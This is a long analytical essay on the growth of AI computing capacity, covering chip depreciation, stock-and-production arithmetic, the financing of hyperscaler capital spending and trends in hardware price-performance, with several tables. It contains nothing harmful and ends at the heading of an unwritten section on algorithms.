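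Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes a contract under which CoreWeave will rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after their launch. Many of those citing such evidence have a financial stake in it. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and CoreWeave and Meta own large numbers of older chips. But the transaction prices support the same conclusion, and SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported in September that A100 rents had risen in China too.

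High rents are evidence of a shortage of chips, and they could fall again if supply caught up. Even then, many old chips would stay in use. The owner has already paid for the chip, so it is worth running as long as the rent covers the running costs, even if the rent is too low to justify the original purchase. A system of eight A100s draws 6.5 kilowatts at full load, or about 0.8 per chip. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 8 cents an hour per chip. Cooling, staff and space add to that, but a rent of $1.35 an hour leaves a wide margin.

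Cloud companies have kept chips much longer than three years. *On GPU Depreciation*, by Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, reports that Microsoft's Azure retired its K80, P100 and P40 chips seven to nine years after launch, and its V100s after about seven and a half. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch. Zeoli writes that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. Counting from launch overstates the average life, because a chip bought two years after launch was kept for two years less.

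The evidence for late 2026 best fits an annual depreciation rate (δ) of about 0.1, or an average chip life of ten years. A rate of 0.33, or an average life of three years, matches the top of Kshirsagar's range. A rate of 0.2 gives the five-year average life that Epoch AI assumed, and is a more cautious choice for planning than 0.1 because the current shortage may not last.

### The stock equation

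The compute stock changes from year to year as follows:

next year's stock = (1 − δ) × this year's stock + production

According to Epoch AI's data, the stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If production grows 2.5× a year, it will reach about 33 million in 2026. If δ is 0.2, owners will lose 20% of the old stock, or 4 million, and end the year with about 49 million instead of 53 million.

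The long-run relation between stock and production is easier to derive if chips arrive and leave continuously. K is the stock and P is the annual rate of production.

1. The stock grows by production minus losses: dK/dt = P − δK.
2. If production grows at a continuous rate g and the stock keeps a fixed ratio to it, the stock must also grow at g: dK/dt = gK.
3. Setting the two equal gives gK = P − δK, and therefore K = P ÷ (g + δ).

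The ratio of the stock to production settles at 1 ÷ (g + δ) wherever it starts, because losses are larger relative to production when the ratio is higher. A higher δ makes the stock smaller at every date, but the stock still ends up growing at g. In Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, assuming average chip lives of three and nine years gave totals that differed by about a quarter, but growth was 2.3× a year in both cases.

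Losses are δK, so the share of production that replaces old chips is δ ÷ (g + δ). A year ago the stock was e^(−g) times its present size, and a fraction e^(−δ) of those chips has survived. Chips less than a year old therefore make up 1 − e^(−(g+δ)) of the current stock.

Production grows 2.5× a year, so g is 0.92. If δ is 0.2, about two-thirds of capacity is less than a year old, 18% of production goes to replacement, and there are 18% fewer AI researchers than if chips lasted forever. If their number grows 7.5× a year, as the last section's estimates suggest, they reach any given number only about five weeks later than they would without chip failures.

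| Depreciation rate (δ) | Growth of production | Stock, in years of current production | Capacity under a year old | Production going to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5× a year | 0.98 | 64% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.3× a year | 2.76 | 30% | 28% |
| 0.1 | None | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.5× a year | 0.90 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 1.3× a year | 2.16 | 37% | 43% |
| 0.2 | None | 5 | 18% | 100% |
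| 0.33 | 2.5× a year | 0.80 | 71% | 26% |
| 0.33 | 1.3× a year | 1.69 | 45% | 56% |
| 0.33 | None | 3.03 | 28% | 100% |

Chip lifespan has little effect on the stock of AI researchers when chip production grows rapidly, which is why Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips in its sales database. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.33 reduces the stock by 18% when production grows 2.5× a year, by 39% when it grows 1.3× a year, and by 70% when it doesn't grow.

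New chips can reduce an old generation to a tiny share of total computing power long before most of the old chips fail. In Epoch AI's 2025 series, Nvidia's Volta generation, which includes the V100, made up 96% of the company's installed capacity at the end of 2019 and 2% at the end of 2024. Only about a quarter of the Volta chips had failed by then.

Old chips contribute even less to the stock of AI researchers than these shares suggest. In Li's estimate for mid-2026, Blackwell and Google's TPU v7 supplied 87% of the capacity for agent work, so scrapping every other AI chip in the world would have reduced the number of agents that could run by only 13%.

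### What happens when production slows

Production would grow about 1.3× a year if spending on chips stopped rising and only better chips increased capacity. With δ at 0.2, the stock would eventually settle at 2.16 years of production instead of 0.90. The stock would grow faster than production for some years as this ratio rose about 2.4-fold.

Suppose the growth of production drops overnight from 2.5× to 1.3× a year. The stock still grows about 2.0× in the first year, then 1.6×, 1.4×, 1.4× and 1.3×. After five years, production is 3.7 times its starting level and the stock is 8.4 times its starting level. The stock would eventually rise 2.8-fold relative to production with δ at 0.1, but only 2.1-fold with δ at 0.33, because chips wear out sooner.

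If production stops growing, the stock keeps rising until losses equal production. With δ at 0.2, the stock is about 1.8 times its starting size after one year and nearly five times after ten. It levels off at 5.6 times, compared with 10 times with δ at 0.1 and 3.8 times with δ at 0.33. After that, the world must keep buying chips at the peak rate just to keep the stock constant, and the number of AI researchers can grow only through better algorithms or a larger share of chips for research.

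The equation assumes that chips of every age are equally likely to leave service, but real chips aren't. On Titan, many failures came at around three and a half years. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the chips leaving today would be those made five years ago. They would equal 1% of current production at 2.5× growth, compared with 18% under the equation, and 27% at 1.3× growth, compared with 43%. The equation therefore overstates replacement while production is growing.

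If every chip lasted exactly five years, losses would also lag a sudden stop in growth. If production had been growing 2.5× a year and then stayed flat, losses would equal 16% of production after three years, 40% after four and 100% after five. A company planning its budget in the third year could badly underestimate what it would soon need to spend to keep its stock of chips constant.

### How a fixed power supply hastens replacement

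So far, companies have kept their old chips running as they added new ones. That requires enough electricity to run both, and some companies are already short of it. In August 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation.

An owner with spare power keeps an old chip as long as its rent covers its running costs. When power is short, running the old chip also means giving up what a new one could earn with the same electricity. An A100 uses about 0.8 kilowatts at full load, and each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's large racks uses 1.7 to 1.9, including its share of the rack's other equipment. Each kilowatt earns about $1.70 an hour running A100s at their December 2025 rent and about $5 running B200s at their November 2026 rent. The B200's price of about $37,000, spread over five years, is about 85 cents per chip per hour, so switching would easily be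 profitable. The gap in earnings is somewhat smaller than this because A100 rents rose during 2026.

Suppose a site uses all of its 100 megawatts of power to run old chips, which together produce 100 units of output, and new chips do three times as much work per watt. The operator buys enough new chips to use 40 megawatts, which adds 120 units. If the site had spare power, its capacity would rise to 220 units. Since it has none, the operator must switch off 40 megawatts of working chips, and capacity rises only to 180. For that year δ is 0.4, even though no chips have failed, and a third of the new capacity only replaces what was switched off.

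Many older data centres can't make this switch. Tom's Hardware reports that they were designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack, while a Blackwell rack needs 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. Until operators rebuild the power supply and cooling, the best use for these buildings is to keep running A100s. Scarce power therefore shortens chips' lives in modern data centres but can lengthen them in old ones.

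When the power supply is fixed, the rule that δ doesn't affect the growth rate also fails, because owners retire chips faster as more new ones arrive. Once new chips fill the 100-megawatt site, its capacity is 300 units and can't rise further until a more efficient generation comes out, however many chips the factories make. If the world's supply of power for AI stopped growing, the stock of AI researchers could grow only as fast as chips' energy efficiency and algorithms improved.

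## How long can compute spending grow faster than the economy?

Rising spending has supplied about two-thirds of the recent growth in compute production, and better chips have supplied the rest. Spending can't outgrow the economy for long, because its share of output would rise every year. Long before that share neared 100%, money for chips would have to come out of housing, health care and all other investment.

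If spending grows at a continuous rate g and output at a rate n, the share changes as follows:

share after t years = share today × e^((g − n) × t)

Setting the left side equal to a ceiling and taking logarithms gives the number of years until spending reaches it:

t = ln(ceiling ÷ share today) ÷ (g − n)

The hyperscalers' capital spending has grown by about 70% a year, so g is 0.53. World output grows by about 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, so n is 0.05. If spending is 1% of world output today, it reaches 10% after ln 10 ÷ (0.53 − 0.05), or 4.8 years.

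### How large is the share today?

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI wrote that worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. That equals almost 1% of world output, or about 3% of US output, though some of the spending takes place outside the US.

Goldman Sachs has since estimated global AI investment at $1.1 trillion for 2026 and $1.8 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). World output is roughly $120 trillion, so AI investment would rise from 0.9% to 1.4% of output in one year. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports Goldman's forecast that US spending would pass an annual rate of $900 billion by the end of 2026, a little under 3% of the economy, and reach $1.4 trillion, or nearly 4%, by the end of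 2027.

Estimates differ partly because forecasters count different things. The research firm Gartner uses a broader definition of AI infrastructure and puts 2026 spending at $1.56 trillion, or 1.3% of world output, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. Epoch AI estimates US investment from official statistics, which do not separate AI from other computing, so it attributes to AI any growth in computer purchases above the 2015–2022 trend. That method misses some AI spending if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for it.

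Company accounts give a rough check. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and equal to an annual rate of $840 billion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. But the total also excludes other buyers such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

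The starting point matters little while spending grows quickly. If spending grows 70% a year, starting from 1.3% instead of 0.9% brings every date forward by about nine months.

### How soon would spending reach a ceiling?

The table shows how many years spending would take to reach different shares of world output, starting from 1% and with output growing 5% a year.

| Growth of spending | 2% of output | 5% of output | 10% of output | 20% of output |
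|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 1.4 years | 3.3 years | 4.8 years | 6.2 years |
| 50% a year | 1.9 years | 4.5 years | 6.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% a year | 3.2 years | 7.5 years | 10.8 years | 14.0 years |
| 20% a year | 5.2 years | 12.1 years | 17.2 years | 22.4 years |

If AI spending grows 70% a year, raising the maximum share of world output spent on AI from 2% to 20% delays the limit by less than five years. Each doubling of that share adds only 1.4 years. Slower spending growth would delay the limit for much longer, but it would also mean fewer chips in the meantime.

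Past investment booms suggest how large a share of GDP AI spending could realistically reach. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that US investment in AI data centres will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Railroad investment averaged 2.24% between 1870 and 1890, according to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*. Interstate highways and the 1990s telecoms expansion each took a little over 1%, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

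Those are averages over many years, and spending in a single year can be much higher. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tunguz puts peak-year spending at 6.0% of US output for railroads, 12.3% for the First World War and 37.8% for the Second World War.

Most AI spending takes place in the United States, so it makes up about three times as large a share of US output as of world output. If that ratio held, 2% of world output would mean about 6% of US output, as much as was spent on the railroads at their peak. At 5% of world output, the US share would be about 15%, more than the US spent on the First World War. The world now invests about a quarter of its output, so a ceiling of 20% would require most of that investment to go to AI. Unless the economy itself changes, a ceiling between 2% and 5% is much more plausible than one of 10%.

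### Who would pay?

The hyperscalers paid for the first years of the boom mostly from their own cash, and that source is running out. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by the five largest rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts put it above $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

Free cash flow is the money a company has left after its running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that it fell by 70% in a year at the four largest spenders, to $62 billion over the latest twelve months. It was negative in the third quarter, when Amazon, Google and Meta together fell $45 billion short and Microsoft had $19 billion left over, according to Finance.ua.

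Companies can fill the gap by borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America forecast that capital spending will reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and exceed operating cash flow by about $163 billion. Lenders could probably cover that shortfall. But if spending grew by another 70% in 2028 and operating cash flow by 20%, the shortfall would be almost $800 billion.

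Van Nieuwerburgh finds that much of the new money comes through leases, joint ventures and loans to separate companies that own the data centres. These arrangements let the industry raise more, but they hide how much debt depends on a handful of tenants. The repayments must eventually come from AI revenue. He calculates that the industry needs revenue of about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn the expected return. CNA reports that he compares this with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is around $100 billion. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to get from there to $3.7 trillion by 2032.

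Revenue has recently grown faster than that. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But revenue can't outgrow the economy forever either, and $3.7 trillion would be over 2% of world output in 2032. Shareholders already have doubts. The four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter reports, as investors reacted to the rising cost of AI.

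### The case for growth until 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that the trend in AI investment can continue to the end of the decade. The cost of training leading models has grown about 2.5× a year, and the leading developers' revenue has grown at a similar pace. Companies' plans for data centres through 2028 also fit the trend. Regulation, a recession or a war could interrupt it. So could a stall in AI capabilities, because companies would have less reason to train larger models and might concentrate on selling the ones they have.

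This evidence is about the largest training systems, which would each cost around $200 billion by 2030, or less than 0.2% of world output. One developer could perhaps afford that even if total spending had stopped growing. The Epoch AI report also projects that the world's total installed capacity will keep growing 2.3× a year. With chips improving 1.3× a year, spending would have to grow by nearly 80% a year, reaching about 8% of world output in 2030. The report makes a good case for the training systems but a much weaker one for total capacity.

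Josh You argued in May 2026 that once the leading developers hold most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute every year only if total production also quadruples every year. With chips improving 1.3× a year, spending would have to triple annually. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, as he suggests it might be, it would pass $9 trillion in 2029 and reach about a fifth of world output in 2030. He concludes that growth at that pace is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

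Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, reaches a similar conclusion from the price of a single training system. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, an increase of about 2.35× a year. At that pace the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers out of reach unless AI has become a "transformative commercial success" by then. Without that success, he expects the growth of the largest systems to fall from 3.55× a year to 1.4× after about 2029.

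The 2028 figure looks easier to reach now that the four largest companies spend $140 billion every two months. Whether the 2030 figure is achievable depends on total worldwide spending. One system would take nearly half of that spending if the total reached $1.7 trillion that year, but less than a tenth if spending had grown by 70% every year. Physical shortages could also slow spending before the money runs out. One commenter on Nesov's post expects a lack of chip factories around 2028, and sites with enough electricity are already scarce.

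### Is growth already easing?

Most financial forecasters expect spending growth to slow from 2027. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts on average forecast that spending will jump once more in 2027 and then stay flat. The investment firm AllianceBernstein, writing on Advisor Perspectives, expects growth to keep falling through 2030. Business Journal Daily reports a forecast of a similar slowdown in the market for data centres of every kind.

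| What the forecast covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI investment (Goldman Sachs) | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion | | 64% in 2027 |
| AI infrastructure (Gartner) | $1.6 trillion | $2.4 trillion | | 53% in 2027 |
| Hyperscalers (analysts' average) | $0.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 42% in 2027, then about 3% a year |
| Five hyperscalers (AllianceBernstein) | $0.8 trillion | | $1.6 trillion | 20% a year |
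| All data centres (market forecast) | $1 trillion | | $1.7 trillion | 14% a year |

So far, the slowdown appears mainly in forecasts. AllianceBernstein wrote in June that growth had peaked at 85% in 2024 and would be 76% in 2026. But in Vanguard's figures, growth rose from 56% in 2024 to 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026. The 84% rise in the third quarter also shows no slowdown.

Forecasts of this spending have been too low before. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* noted that companies and analysts expected 2026 spending to fall short of the $770 billion implied by the 70% trend. Vanguard now puts 2026 spending at $777 billion. AllianceBernstein itself notes that AI companies' spending plans rose by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026.

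Forecasts for a fixed list of companies also leave out new spenders. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion over the same period, and including it raises the combined growth to 56%.

Even so, a slowdown in 2027 is likely. Economists at several large banks think growth in US AI investment has peaked, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, though JPMorgan's team expects "only a benign moderation". Goldman expects AI investment's share of GDP to rise fastest in the first half of 2027. Dollar figures also currently overstate the growth in compute. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise by 81% in 2027, but attributes part of that to more expensive memory.

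Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion projection also leaves little room for growth after 2027. If US spending follows Goldman's path, roughly $2.4 trillion of that total will have been spent by the end of 2027. That leaves about $1.6 trillion a year for the next five years, close to the annual rate of spending at the end of 2027. If spending grew by 70% a year from then on, the total would reach $10.3 trillion by autumn 2030.

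The forecasts for 2027 are based on firm plans, while those for 2030 are mostly guesses. A gradual slowdown seems more likely than either an immediate plateau or four more years of 70% growth. For example, growth of 60% in 2027, then 40%, 25% and 15%, would raise AI spending from 1% to about 2.6% of world output by 2030. Spending could rise further if revenue kept tripling every year, or stop growing sooner if lenders lost confidence.

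### Growth at a constant share of output

Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as output. Its continuous growth rate then falls from 0.53 a year during the boom to 0.05. The lower rate includes inflation because chip prices are normally quoted in current dollars. Any further growth in compute production must come from better chips, unless AI-driven growth raises output and the ceiling with it.

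A higher ceiling on compute spending as a share of output would give the world more chips, but their number would not grow any faster. If spending were capped at 5% of output, companies would buy twice as many chips every year as they would at 2.5%, and so could run about twice as many AI researchers.

Companies could also spend more on chips without raising their total spending. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a new AI campus, and the building and its power supply account for the rest. Google reports almost the same split. Buildings last for decades, so a company that stopped adding sites could spend up to 50% more on equipment from the same budget. That would be a one-time increase in compute production, spread over a few years.

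Spending could also overshoot the ceiling and then fall, as it did after the railroad and telecoms booms. The stock of chips would shrink more slowly than spending, and could even keep growing. Suppose production had been growing 2.5× a year, then suddenly halved and stayed at that level, with 20% of chips leaving service each year. The stock would still grow by about a third in the following year and eventually level off at 2.8 times its size when production fell.

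## How much growth would better chips supply on their own?

Once spending stops growing, compute production grows at the same rate as price-performance, the computing capacity that a dollar of hardware buys. The 30% a year used in the calculations so far comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), which Epoch AI published just as Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips in volume. Epoch AI later measured price-performance in a different way and found that it has grown about 49% a year since 2023.

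The newer figure covers 24 chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. It measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Between early 2023 and late 2025, performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second.

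The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, and the result depends a lot on the period. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. From the first quarter to the last, it grew 40% a year. A longer comparison brings the figure back up to 49% a year over nine years. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times the work, so a dollar buys 37 times as much. For ordinary processors, an earlier Epoch AI study cites a doubling time of 2.3 years, or 35% a year.

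The higher estimate of price-performance growth, 1.49× a year, also explains the recent growth in chip sales better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in new compute at 2.5× a year. Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 1.7× a year, which gives 2.5× when multiplied by 1.49 but only 2.2× when multiplied by 1.3. If the higher estimate is right, better chips supplied about 43% of recent growth in compute production instead of a third, and that growth would slow somewhat less if spending stopped growing.

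### Arithmetic, memory and electricity

A chip's price-performance depends on what the buyer uses it for. The table combines Epoch AI's prices and performance figures with the memory speeds in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The GB300's price is inferred from its performance figures.

| Chip | Price | Bit-operations per dollar (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
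| H100 | $26,000 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 | About $37,000 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| GB300 | About $42,000 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The GB300 costs more than the GB200 but reads memory no faster, so memory bandwidth per dollar fell. A company that bought H100s in early 2023 and GB300s in late 2025 got 47% more bit-operations per dollar each year but only 25% more bandwidth per dollar. Bit-operations matter more for reading long inputs, while bandwidth matters more for writing output.

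Chips improved more at running AI agents than either measure implies. On Li's index of agent work, one GB300 does eight times as much as an H200, so at these prices a dollar buys about five times as much agent work. The expected 2.2-fold improvement from Nvidia's next platform will add much less per dollar, especially as the new chips will probably cost more.

Computation per watt has grown about 40% a year, doubling every two years, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Rahman compares chips on 16-bit numbers, on which the H100 does up to 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt. The 40% rate falls between the older estimate of price-performance growth, 30% a year, and the newer one, 49%. If the world held both its spending and its power supply for AI constant, money would limit growth in computing power under the older estimate, and electricity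 would under the newer one.

Chips also use only part of the power in AI data centres, with GPUs using about 40%, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If chips became 40% more efficient while cooling, networking and everything else used as much energy per operation as before, the data centre would do only 13% more computation per watt.

### Why prices and production costs can move apart

Nvidia sells its chips for several times what they cost to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a gross margin of about 80%. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, which exclude research and software. Nvidia's margin on all its sales is lower, around 75%, partly because it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems that probably have lower margins.

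With a mark-up this large, the price per unit of computation can fall while production costs rise, or stay high while those costs fall. Google and Amazon avoid this mark-up by designing their own chips and paying only their manufacturing partners. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the GB300. If every buyer could get chips on those terms, the one-time gain would equal three and a half years of progress at 30% a year.

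Production costs have recently been rising because of memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The late 2025 share could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if every cost estimate is off in the least favourable direction. Total component spending more than doubled in a year, to $52 billion. Newer chips carry much more memory, and only three companies make it. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

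In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions" in the memory market and said prices would rise again in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026). Nvidia expects its margin to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72%. At a 71.5% margin, each $100 of sales costs $28.50 to produce instead of $25, an increase of 14%. Nvidia is absorbing some of the higher cost and passing on the rest. Dagens PS's *Nvidia varnar* (2026) reports server price increases of more than 15% for some large customers, after an earlier increase in July. A 15% increase would cut a year's 30% gain to 13%. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, so it doesn't include these increases.

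The research firm TrendForce forecasts that memory and storage chips will rise from 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, according to UDN's *成本高漲、毛利率往下滑 輝達證實伺服器將漲價* (2026). The 2027 figure is hard to believe, since all computing equipment makes up only about two-thirds of the cost of a new AI campus.

Companies that rent chips have fared worse than those that buy them. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and rents for the B300 have risen more than 60% since its launch, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). A laboratory renting the same chips on a flat budget would have had to run fewer AI researchers in 2026.

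A plateau in AI spending would probably reverse some of these increases. Nvidia has promised suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier. The latest rise came mainly from multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If Nvidia's sales stalled, it would have more memory than it needed, and it and the memory makers would have to compete harder on price. Price-performance could then improve faster than usual for a few years, regardless of progress in the underlying technology.

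### What flat spending would deliver

If compute per dollar improves 30% a year, flat spending buys twice as much compute every 2.6 years and almost 14 times as much after a decade. If spending grows with the economy at 5% a year, the decade's increase is about 22-fold. The installed stock of compute would grow faster than production at first. After a boom in which production grew 2.5× a year, and with a fifth of chips leaving service annually, ten years of flat spending would raise the stock about 33-fold.

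The table shows how much research progress would result from different rates of hardware improvement. It assumes that algorithms and the share of compute used for research stay the same, so the number of AI researchers grows only as fast as compute production. It also assumes that human research effort grows 1% a year and that technology initially grows 1% a year, with β at 3.1 and λ at 1.

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Doubling time | Production after ten years | Progress in ten years if AI starts at 10% of research input | Progress in ten years if AI does all research |
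|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4-fold | 10 years' worth | 17 years' worth |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 9-fold | 11 years' worth | 25 years' worth |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold | 12 years' worth | 30 years' worth |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold | 17 years' worth | 53 years' worth |

Better chips alone would therefore keep the pace of discovery roughly steady once AI supplies a tenth of research input, even if chips improved half as fast as the older trend. If AI started at 1% of research input and chips improved 30% a year, technology growth would fall to about 0.91% after eight years and return to 1% in the fourteenth. A century of progress in a decade is out of reach in every row, because it requires the number of AI researchers to multiply by 1.83 each year even if AI does all the research from the start.

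### Gains that happen only once

*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) puts growth in performance per chip at about 35% a year. Some of that improvement comes from sources that run out. Epoch AI reports that raw operations per second grew only about 20% a year, with further gains from shorter number formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits that do only the kind of multiplication AI models need. A designer can devote most of a chip to tensor cores only once.

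The gains from using shorter numbers are also limited. In three generations, Nvidia's main chips went from 16-bit formats to 8-bit and then 4-bit. Each halving roughly doubles the operations a chip can do, but only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit, and models lose accuracy well before that. Epoch AI's count of bit-operations leaves out most of this gain, so losing it would slow the 49% trend less than it would slow growth in the useful work developers get from each chip.

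Smaller transistors have been the most durable source of growth, but they now affect only a small part of a chip's cost. The logic die, which does the arithmetic, accounts for less than 15% of the B200's production cost, so the chip would still cost more than $5,400 to make if the die were free. A die with twice as many transistors can do twice the arithmetic, but when a model is generating output, it also needs about twice the memory bandwidth to be fully used, so making that work cheaper depends increasingly on cheaper memory.

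Advanced packaging lets Nvidia put two large dies in each B200. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 35% of these packages fail, and each failure wastes the dies and memory inside. Better yields would therefore lower costs for some time, but at most by the amount that failures now add.

### Does hardware progress depend on rising sales?

Nesov forecasts that growth in the largest training systems will slow to 1.4× a year, assuming that price-performance keeps improving at that rate after spending levels off. One commenter on his post doubted that assumption. Sustaining the pace of hardware improvement probably takes exponentially growing research spending, and Nvidia funds its research from chip sales. If sales stopped growing, the commenter argued, research spending would too, and hardware gains would fall to nearly zero.

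Nesov replied that 1.4× was an anchor to reason from and that he wasn't especially confident in it. He argued that people have always struggled to predict what would keep chips improving, and chips improved anyway. He added that semiconductor advances take many years, so research funded by the current boom may produce results in the 2030s. But if spending has not clearly been a major factor in recent hardware progress, he saw no obvious reason why it must become one because of the boom.

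The sales data give his last argument some support. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's series rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, while price-performance grew perhaps one and a half times as fast as in the older estimate. But sales are a poor measure of research, and the chips sold in 2025 came from work that began years earlier. The evidence can't yet show whether higher spending on chips has a weak effect on price-performance or a delayed one.

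The idea production function gives an answer between the two positions. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip research had to grow about 7% a year to sustain the past pace of improvement. If it stopped growing, a 30% annual rate of improvement would fall gradually to about 22% after five years and 17% after ten, and chips would improve 7-fold over the decade instead of 14-fold. Even if chip companies' research budgets grew as fast as the economy, the number of researchers they could pay would barely rise, because salaries grow with the economy too.

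A sharp fall in research budgets would do more damage than a plateau. If a bust halved research effort, improvement would immediately fall to about 14% a year. Part of the money for new capacity already depends on AI demand. Epoch AI says large customers have reportedly offered to finance the memory maker SK Hynix's new production lines and some of its most expensive machines. Phones and other products would still pay for some research, as the sceptical commenter conceded.

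Another commenter, working from the supply side, estimated that computing performance per square millimetre of chip has grown about 1.35× a year, with transistor density contributing 1.25× and Nvidia's designs 1.1×. He expected density growth to slow to between 1.1× and 1.2× a year. He still projected that price-performance would grow 1.4× a year through 2045, because he also expected cheaper manufacturing and a one-time fourfold gain from a smaller Nvidia margin.

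That fourfold gain is too large. Nesov pointed out that Nvidia's equipment accounts for only about $22 billion of the $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. At a 75% margin, Nvidia's gross profit is about a third of the total cost. If Nvidia sold at cost, the same budget would buy 1.5 times as much computing power, equal to about a year and a half of progress at 30% a year. Without most of the fourfold gain, the commenter's numbers give growth closer to 1.3× a year.

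Nesov and the commenter nevertheless agreed that total compute could grow about 1.55× a year from 2028 to 2045 if AI does not transform the economy first. Nesov's estimate combines 1.1× growth in spending with 1.4× growth in price-performance, and the commenter's combines 1.3× from making more chips with 1.2× from making better ones. Neither estimate assumes flat spending. If spending were flat, 30% a year would be a reasonable starting growth rate, falling towards 15% or 20% over the decade unless chip research gains a new source of effort.

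### Could AI do the chip research?

AI systems that do chip research could supply that effort, because their number grows as chips improve. Suppose the number of human chip researchers stays flat and AI systems do a quarter of the work. If the number of AI systems grows 30% a year, total effort grows about 7% a year, which is enough to sustain the trend without better algorithms. If AI starts with a tenth of the work, its share reaches a quarter in a little over four years, and in the meantime improvement slows only to about 27% a year.

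AI can probably take over chip design sooner than manufacturing research. Designers work mostly in software and can test their designs in simulation. To develop a smaller transistor, engineers must process real wafers on scarce machines, and extra AI researchers can't make those experiments run faster. On the commenter's estimates, though, density has contributed more than twice as much to performance growth as design. If AI raised the contribution of design from 1.1× to 1.2× a year and density kept its past pace, performance per square millimetre would grow 1.5× a year. If density growth also slowed to 1.1× a year, performance would grow only 1.32× a year, slightly less than before AI helped.

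## How much growth would better algorithms supply on their own?

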